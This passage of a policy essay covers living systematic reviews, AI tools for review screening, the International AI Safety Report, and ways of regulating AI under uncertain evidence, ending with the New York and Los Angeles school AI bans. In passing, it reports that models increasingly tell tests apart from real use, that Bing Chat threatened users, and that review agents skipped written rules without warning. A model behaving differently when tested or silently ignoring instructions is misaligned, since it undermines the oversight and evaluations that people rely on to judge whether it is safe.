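De Silva and colleagues compared 16 of the reviews with a full list of Covid-19 trials kept for Australia's guidelines. The reviews covered 118 of the relevant trials and missed 119, which together had more than 36,000 participants. Most of the missing trials came out after the latest version of the review, but 49 appeared while a finished manuscript was waiting for publication. The median time from search to publication was 152 days.

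Six authors explained in interviews why their teams had slowed down. Funding ended, clinicians went back to their normal work, and editing took longer. Within three months, Cochrane had published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, but none of the 13 submitted later. One team gave up on a review of diagnostic tests because it kept finding poor studies and learned nothing new from them. Several authors thought their conclusions were still right, and they may have been, but readers could not tell. Turner and McDonald helped write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews and favour the method, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

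Other publishers did no better at keeping living reviews current. De Silva and colleagues cite one survey in which 38% of 213 living reviews had been updated, and another in which about a quarter of 64 Covid-19 reviews had. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations* describes a survey of 76 reviews in which 42% of those with an update schedule had gone more than three times their planned interval without an update, and none had been announced as retired. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* found that half of the publications from 76 living reviews were partial updates and only 16% were full ones.

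A review can be kept current if a team keeps working on it. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes Cochrane's review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking, which has had monthly searches and three full updates in two years. The review's version history lists new studies each month, so readers can see which ones are waiting to be included.

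### COVID-NMA and WHO's drug guideline

The largest living reviews of the pandemic were network meta-analyses, which use a shared comparator to compare treatments that no trial has tested against each other. If one drug lowers the death rate by four percentage points compared with usual care and another lowers it by one, the first is about three points better, though this estimate includes the error of both comparisons. COVID-NMA, an international project led by Cochrane's French centre, kept a live map of registered trials and a database of their results. Britain's guideline agency NICE and South Africa's health department could run their own analyses using the database.

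According to Cochrane training material, the COVID-NMA team reconsidered every choice as data arrived, as well as adding studies. For example, its plan moved from one large network of all treatments towards smaller groups of similar studies. Grouping matters when the disease is changing, because a review that pools every antibody trial since 2020 averages results from variants that the drugs could stop with results from variants that they could not. Splitting the trials by variant avoids this problem but leaves fewer patients in each group.

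*Therapeutics for COVID-19* explains that WHO based its Covid-19 drug guideline on living network meta-analyses. WHO had to revise the guideline as new trial results and new variants appeared. The first recommendation, for steroids, came out on 2 September 2020, 78 days after RECOVERY announced its dexamethasone result. That was nearly as long as the trial had taken. WHO spent part of that time pooling the result with those of other steroid trials, which made the recommendation firmer, but British hospitals used the drug throughout.

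### Updating with AI

Screening is the most repetitive part of a living review, and language models already do it well. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared otto-SR, a language-model workflow, with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews. Otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies, while the researchers found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the irrelevant records. At these rates, in an update with 10,000 records, 50 of them relevant, otto-SR would miss about two relevant studies and the researchers about nine.

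The same team used otto-SR to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews. The tool found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. After people had checked the output, two results were newly statistically significant and one no longer was.

AI models differ in how many eligible studies they find when screening titles and abstracts. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews. Two of them found at least 90% of the eligible studies, while the third found between 77% and 89%. Human screeners also miss relevant studies. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes one that two people overlooked and two models caught.

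Extracting the numbers is harder. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested five models on reviews of dangerous pathogens such as Ebola and Lassa viruses. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1, based on the share of its extracted values that were correct and the share of all correct values that it found. No model averaged above 0.67, and the researchers concluded that the models were not reliable enough to use without supervision.

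On clinical trials, otto-SR had extracted 93.1% of data points correctly, against 79.7% for people. The tasks differ, because an epidemiological paper may report the same quantity for several age groups and places, and a model has to match each number to its context. The scoring also differed, because the otto-SR team had people settle disagreements without knowing the source of each answer, while the pathogen study treated the experts' published extractions as correct, so any expert's mistake counted against the models. Newer models have since replaced some of those the pathogen study tested, so today's best models would probably score higher.

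How a team uses a model also affects the errors. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked for 12 rows of trial results in a single request, and it made errors in eight rows and left out two. A system that split the work among several agents running the same model got every row right. This was one table from one trial, so it shows that such errors can happen but is weaker evidence of how well splitting the work prevents them. In *PARIS*, a test of agents that run a whole review, Cruz (2026) reports that the agents sometimes skipped written rules without warning and that the numbers they wrote were the least reliable part of the output.

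A wrong number does more harm in a living review than in an ordinary one, because it carries over into every later version. A sensible division of labour is for a model to screen studies and for people to check each number that enters the analysis. The studies already in the review can be used to test the model. If a review includes 60 studies and the model finds all of them, its sensitivity is probably above 95%. The test is less convincing if the model's training data included the published review, or if new studies use different vocabulary.

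Cochrane is running a trial of AI tools for evidence reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which is modelled on platform trials of drugs so that tools can join or leave without restarting the trial. Each tool is compared with the usual human process. Cochrane picked two tools from 48 submissions, kept five in reserve and aimed for results in late 2026.

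### The International AI Safety Report

Living reviews have spread beyond medicine. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), for example, tracks how generative AI affects mathematics learning, and includes preprints to shorten the delay. The best-known evidence report on AI, the International AI Safety Report, uses a looser arrangement. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025.

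Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in the foreword to the first of two shorter "Key Updates" to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year. The first update covers AI capabilities and the risks that follow from them, and the second covers technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, 2025). The Australian government's copies are dated 15 October (*First key update*, 2025) and 25 November 2025 (*Second key update*, 2025). The second full edition of the report followed on 3 February 2026.

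Readers therefore went almost nine months without an update and then got three publications in 16 weeks. Spacing the two updates evenly would have cut the longest gap to about four months. The arrangement still has advantages over a true living review. A short update on one topic needs fewer authors and reviewers than a new edition. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so no panel has to renegotiate its advice when there is a new finding.

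Some of its findings go out of date more slowly than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The edition used evidence published before December 2025. If the length of task kept tripling every year, it would have reached an hour and a half by December 2026, and METR's estimates suggest that progress has sped up since. The growth rate was more useful to a reader than the level, as it is for case counts early in an outbreak.

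### What a faster review cannot fix

A living review shortens only the time between a study's publication and its appearance in a summary. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial of a medical AI model tests a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. If a review adds five months, the evidence is 26 months old when a ministry reads it. A living review that adds one month reduces this only to 22 months. For a trial published six months after its data were collected, the same improvement cuts the age from 11 months to seven.

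A living review also needs new studies to include. For the 2026 Ebola outbreak, a living review of trials of vaccines against Bundibugyo virus would have had no efficacy results to add between May and December. A ministry would have gained more in those months from helping the Tumaini trial start sooner. Living reviews were better suited to Covid-19 drugs, because hundreds of trials reported at unpredictable times and many were too small to be conclusive alone.

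### When an update is worth its cost

An update is worth doing if it costs less than the chance that it changes the conclusion multiplied by the benefit of that change until the next update. Suppose a full update costs $24,000. Each month there is a fixed chance that new studies make the review's conclusion wrong, and a wrong conclusion does harm worth a fixed amount a month until corrected. If updates follow a schedule, a longer interval between them saves money but leaves errors uncorrected for longer.

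The alternative is a monthly search costing $1,000, with a full update only when the search finds something that might matter. Suppose that three of every four such updates turn out to change nothing. (The costs and harms are invented, but a 1% monthly chance is close to the rate implied by a median life of 5.5 years.)

| Chance per month that the conclusion becomes wrong | Harm per month while it is wrong | Best fixed interval | Total cost per month, fixed schedule | Total cost per month, monthly search |
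|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | 10 months | $4,800 | $2,200 |
| 5% | $50,000 | just under 5 months | $10,550 | $7,050 |
| 1% | $5,000 | 35 months | $1,450 | $2,000 |

The totals include both spending and the harm from wrong conclusions. Monthly searching has the lower total in the first two rows, but in the third the decision is too small to justify it, and an ordinary update about every three years is better. If AI tools cut the cost of a full update by three quarters, the best fixed interval between updates in the first row would fall from ten months to five.

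The calculation leaves out the time needed to write and publish an update, which is the same under both plans. If each conclusion that becomes wrong causes $50,000 of harm a month, it causes $250,000 of harm during a five-month wait, roughly ten times the cost of the update. A journal that published corrections within a month would prevent most of that harm.

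## Making rules for a fast-changing technology

A team that runs a living review can correct it next month, but a legislature may need years to pass a law and more years to amend it, so lawmakers often write rules for technology they haven't seen yet. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell what it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

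The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, a risk that adds to Collingridge's worry about technology becoming hard to change. Those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, and waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. According to the report, testing before release has become less reliable because models can more often distinguish tests from real use.

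### How much evidence a rule should need

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, partly because it targeted future risks that nobody had yet observed. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring evidence of a risk before regulating it can stop that evidence from ever appearing.

AI companies hold much of what is known about AI and have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down hazards, because the documents may later be read in court. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers have taken money from the industry. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for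 more research to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to hurry a process rule, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 process rules, including a register of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while Britain and Canada had adopted one each.

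Casper and colleagues' targets included a 2024 article by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues objected that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to AI companies. The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. In 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, who this time disclosed their industry interests, proposed rules to speed up the gathering of evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, and track harms after release. They also want legal protection for independent researchers, who may break a company's terms of service when they test its safeguards.

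Arvind Narayanan, one of those co-authors, is more sceptical in his work with Sayash Kapoor. According to Casper and colleagues, the two Princeton researchers hold that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, because there is no past record to calibrate against. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right and invest in resilience, meaning defences that help whichever forecast turns out to be right. Better computer security is an example, since it also stops attackers who don't use AI. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted developers because that would concentrate power and could make society more fragile.

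Building resilience first makes sense because its value depends little on the prior. Policymakers still need a prior, though, because some harms may come too fast, or be too large, for general defences to absorb.

Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the risks of AI. They may be right about the cost, but an agency gains nothing from a disclosure rule if it has no staff to read the reports or no power to act on them.

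### Whether evidence comes from waiting or from use

Economists have modelled how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful, and two of the best-known answers conflict. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy that can move, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster damages every sector that uses the new technology, and some of those sectors can't return to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

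A planner should move a sector to the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain, the sector's output with the new technology minus its output with the old. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the chance that it arrives in a given year if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds the old output the sector would lose forever to the damage beyond the new output. Damage is δ times output, g_O and g_N are the two growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future.

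In their example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the affected sectors are stuck. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. By the formula, a sector that would suffer damage of twice its output should wait about 29 years at the slower rate and 37 at the faster one.

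A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities, while most of its benefit lies so far in the future that a few years' delay loses little of it. The waits are also long because the two technologies in the example start out equal, so early adopters gain nothing at first. A technology that is already much better than the old one would justify shorter waits.

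Private firms bear only part of the damage a new technology causes, so they adopt it too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes, or a rule that bars the technology until a set date from the sectors where it could do the most harm, and leaves other sectors free to adopt it. They note that adoption may be irreversible in schools, because it may be impossible to remove chatbots even if they turn out to harm learning.

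Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, traces the advice to adopt AI slowly to an assumption about learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harm as time passes, however few of them use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only through use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share of the economy that adopted it in the first.

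Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that the damage is 3 if it is harmful, and that the planner weights the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If people learn from use and can reverse adoption, the limit rises to (1 + 0.9) / (3 + 0.9), or 49%. Between these limits, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful. The table shows the best share to adopt in the first period. For learning with time, it assumes that a laboratory has a 50% chance of discovering a real harm.

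| Chance that AI is harmful | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning with time, reversible | Learning with time, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | All | All |
| 30% | All | 59% | All | None |
| 35% | All | 46% | None | None |
| 45% | All | None | None | None |

Planners who agree that the chance of harm is 35% could reasonably adopt AI everywhere, in almost half the economy or nowhere, depending only on how they think people learn and whether they think adoption can be reversed.

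Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model helps people break into computer networks, but not what several years of AI help does to a child's education. Even for harms that can't be studied in a laboratory, Gans's model overstates the need for wide adoption. The precision of a comparison depends on the number of participants and hardly at all on their share of the population, so a randomised trial of 30,000 pupils is about as informative in a district of 600,000 as in one of 60,000. Gans recognises that a planner with more than two periods might begin with a small share of the population and accept the loss in order to learn.

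Wide use of a technology also produces little evidence unless someone measures the results. Pupils have had chatbots since late 2022, but Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* describes districts buying AI tools with almost no way to find out whether they work.

### Five tools compared

Lawmakers can use several tools together. The tools differ in what they teach, how hard they are to undo and how they go wrong.

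| Tool | What it teaches | Cost of reversing it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing duties | What developers know, and how systems behave in tests | Low | Nobody acts on the reports, or systems behave differently in tests |
| Trigger rules | Whether a named quantity has passed a set level | Low until the rule fires | The reading is late, wrong or open to dispute |
| Sunset and review clauses | Nothing, unless someone gathers evidence before the date | Low, because the rule lapses by itself | Legislators renew the rule without examining it, or let a good one lapse |
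| Temporary bans | Nothing, unless studies continue under an exemption | Low in law, often high in politics | Use moves elsewhere, and the ban ends with the question still open |
| Postponement | What regulators and firms work out while they prepare | Needs a new law, and wastes the effort of firms that prepared early | Firms stop preparing and ask for more time |

Disclosure and testing duties are the best place to start, because the other four tools, including triggers and reviews, need evidence that these duties can supply. The main weakness of these duties is that developers choose what to write. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so that a careless report could count against the company that wrote it.

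A duty can also go out of date because of how it defines the models it covers. Many proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power is a poor measure of risk but think it may be the only workable one until governments can test models themselves. Using a poor measure does little harm in a registration rule, where a few firms fill in a form they didn't need to, but it would do much more harm in a ban.

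### Trigger rules and Anthropic's threshold

People who disagree about when AI will become able to do something dangerous can still agree on what should happen when it does. This is why Bommasani and his co-authors recommend trigger rules for AI policy. They note that governments already use such rules in fiscal and disaster policy.

Two Covid-19 rules show how much a threshold rule depends on the data that trigger it. The FDA's 5% limit on resistant variants took effect early enough to spare most patients a useless drug, while Germany's thresholds took effect late because the hospital figures were incomplete.

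A trigger also has to leave time for the response, and one set early enough to do so may fall within the measurement's margin of error. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs new safeguards by the time AI has made its research four times as fast as before. The speed doubles every six months, measuring it takes three months, and installing the safeguards takes six. The trigger then has to fire at 4 / 2^(9/6), or about 1.4 times the old speed. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a measurement of that quality would be too imprecise to determine whether the speed had passed 1.4.

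When evidence lags behind the technology, developers can take precautions unless tests rule out the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025. They released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A company can also base the trigger on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company meets if it either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

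Using a forecast saves the months that measurement would take. In the illustrative case, the company could begin installing safeguards as soon as it expected the speed to reach four times the old one, without waiting to confirm 1.4. A threshold that either observation or expectation can trip will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms. This is worthwhile when the response causes little disruption and is easy to undo, and less so as the response approaches a full halt. The break-even probability worked out earlier for epidemics shows how likely the danger must be to justify acting.

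The drawback is that the company making the forecast decides when the response starts, and the response would slow its own work. A company could delay a forecast as easily as a government can delay a lockdown. Outsiders have little to check Anthropic's forecast against. Five days before the filing, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The redactions and the understatement are both reasons to give an outside body access to the full evidence and the power to declare that a company has met its threshold.

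### Expiry dates and the EU's postponement

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, and a review clause requires someone to reconsider it. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had both. Its temporary powers were due to lapse after two years, and every six months the House of Commons could vote to end them sooner. Members of Parliament kept the powers each time, but each vote covered all of them at once, so members had little chance to drop the useless ones and keep the rest.

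The best date for a review depends on how fast the evidence ages. If new families of AI models keep replacing old ones every six to nine months, a review after five years will come seven to ten generations after the models that lawmakers had in mind. A yearly review suits AI better, but only if lawmakers also commission a study that will be finished before it. Without new research, they will go into the review with the same beliefs they hold now.

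The EU has recently delayed part of its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most of these systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). By the later date, four years after the Act came into force, five to eight generations of models will have passed if the pace stays the same.

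There was a good case for waiting, because the Act leaves the details of compliance to technical standards, and the standards were late. Firms that have to guess at them may spend money on the wrong things. The European Commission first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the two dates. The amendment that passed has fixed dates instead, which are easier for firms to plan around but will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

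The delay also leaves regulators with less evidence. The postponed duties include assessing risks, keeping technical documentation and building systems that log what they do. These are mostly process rules, the kind that Casper and colleagues say governments should adopt quickly when they know little. Legislators could have required firms to keep a short list of records from August 2026 and postponed everything else. By December 2027, regulators would have had 16 months of records to help them judge which of the remaining duties mattered. The EU still collects some evidence through its separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, but those duties reveal little about how an employer's hiring software treats applicants.

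Postponing a rule has an advantage over a sunset clause for people who want the rule. If legislators do nothing, a rule with a sunset clause expires, whereas a postponed rule takes effect, so anyone who wants another delay has to win another vote.

### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of AI for a year. New York's rules stop pupils up to eighth grade (about age 14) from using it. That is about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the district's pupils (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). The ban covers chatbots and AI tutors, with exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English (Taitt, *No AI until high school*). High schools may use a limited set of approved tools.

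Los Angeles went further and barred all its estimated 378,000 pupils from using generative AI on district devices. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the decision surprised the school board.

Los Angeles and New York had both restricted ChatGPT in schools before they imposed their AI moratoriums, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Los Angeles banned it in December 2022, and New York blocked it in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy. In March 2026 New York proposed letting teachers make most decisions about pupils' use of AI, but it withdrew the plan after parents protested.

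Districts had little evidence to go on, whatever they chose. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed 1,686 papers for the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in November 2026, and found 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Of these, 32 had appeared in the nine months to June 2026, but only five of those tested pupils' use of AI in American schools. Most of the other new papers studied university students.

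Findings on whether AI helps students learn are mixed, and some have already shifted. Pupils seem more likely to learn when AI explains material than when it does the work for them, though neither kind of use helps consistently. The previous edition, in March, included studies in which Turkish high-school pupils and American undergraduates did worse in tests without AI after using general chatbots. Two newer studies found that American college students did better after using chatbots to learn unfamiliar material. Walker and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how students used the tool, but the studies don't establish this. Where gains lasted, researchers had followed students for only three days to a week.

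More papers won't necessarily help. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool research on AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

At the recent rate, six or seven more studies of pupils' use of AI in American schools will appear in a year. The bans could lower that number by removing nearly a million pupils from the pool researchers could study. Pupils can still use chatbots elsewhere, and Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* that schools can't control what pupils do on their own devices at home.

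New York could learn from the AI pilots it is running in its high schools. But Mills Rodrigo reports that a coalition of teachers, pupils and parents complains that the policy has no measures for evaluating the tools. If the pilots have neither measures nor comparison classes, the district will learn little from them this year.

### What a trial during the ban would be worth

The steps described so far can show whether New York should run a proper trial in the grades covered by the ban. Suppose the district is considering one AI tutor for its 600,000 younger pupils, and each pupil either gains two weeks of learning a year from it or loses three. The learning figures here are illustrative.

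The tutor is worth using if the prior probability that it helps is above 3 / (2 + 3), or 60%. The Stanford findings are mixed enough that one reasonable official could estimate 50% and keep the ban, while another could estimate 70% and lift it.

The district has to decide by the summer of 2027 what to do in the next school year. A trial that starts in January and tests pupils in May could have results in July, but a two-year study would finish too late.

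Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that new models, or new habits among pupils, turn a helpful tutor into a harmful one or the reverse. A finding about whether the tutor helps then keeps 70% of its predictive strength after a year, so its half-life is just under two years.

If the trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, its result will be right about the following year 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the time. For the official who gives the tutor a 50% chance of helping, the expected gain from using it after a good result is 0.71 × 2 − 0.29 × 3 = 0.55 weeks of learning per pupil. Good results come half the time, so the trial is worth 0.275 weeks per pupil, or 165,000 weeks across the district.

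| Chance that the tutor helps now | Choice for next year without a trial | Value of the trial in weeks of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Keep the ban | 0 |
| 50% | Keep the ban | 165,000 |
| 70% | Allow the tutor | 219,000 |
| 90% | Allow the tutor | 0 |

The two officials disagree about the ban, but both should want the trial, since it is useful to anyone who isn't already nearly sure.

The trial itself would do little harm. If 15,000 pupils used the tutor and another 15,000 did not, the official who says 50% would expect to lose at most 7,500 weeks of learning, plus the staff time. The trial would be worth running unless the chance of a reversal within a year was almost one in three or higher.

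The ban makes it easier to find a comparison group that works without AI. METR struggled to find developers who would do so, but in a district with a ban every class already does, at least during lessons. Home use makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect, so researchers should ask pupils about it and test them without AI. The district should also compare classes where the tutor only explains with classes where it will produce answers. A finding about how pupils use AI should outlast one about a single product, and researchers can add newer tools to the same trial as they appear.

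The trial has this value only if the district can lift the ban afterwards. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either district tries. If the district had only an even chance of lifting the ban after a good result, the trial would be worth 82,500 weeks to the official who says 50%. The district could improve its chances by announcing, before the trial starts, which result would end the ban and which would extend it. Parents and teachers could then argue about the standard before anyone knew whether the tutor had met it.
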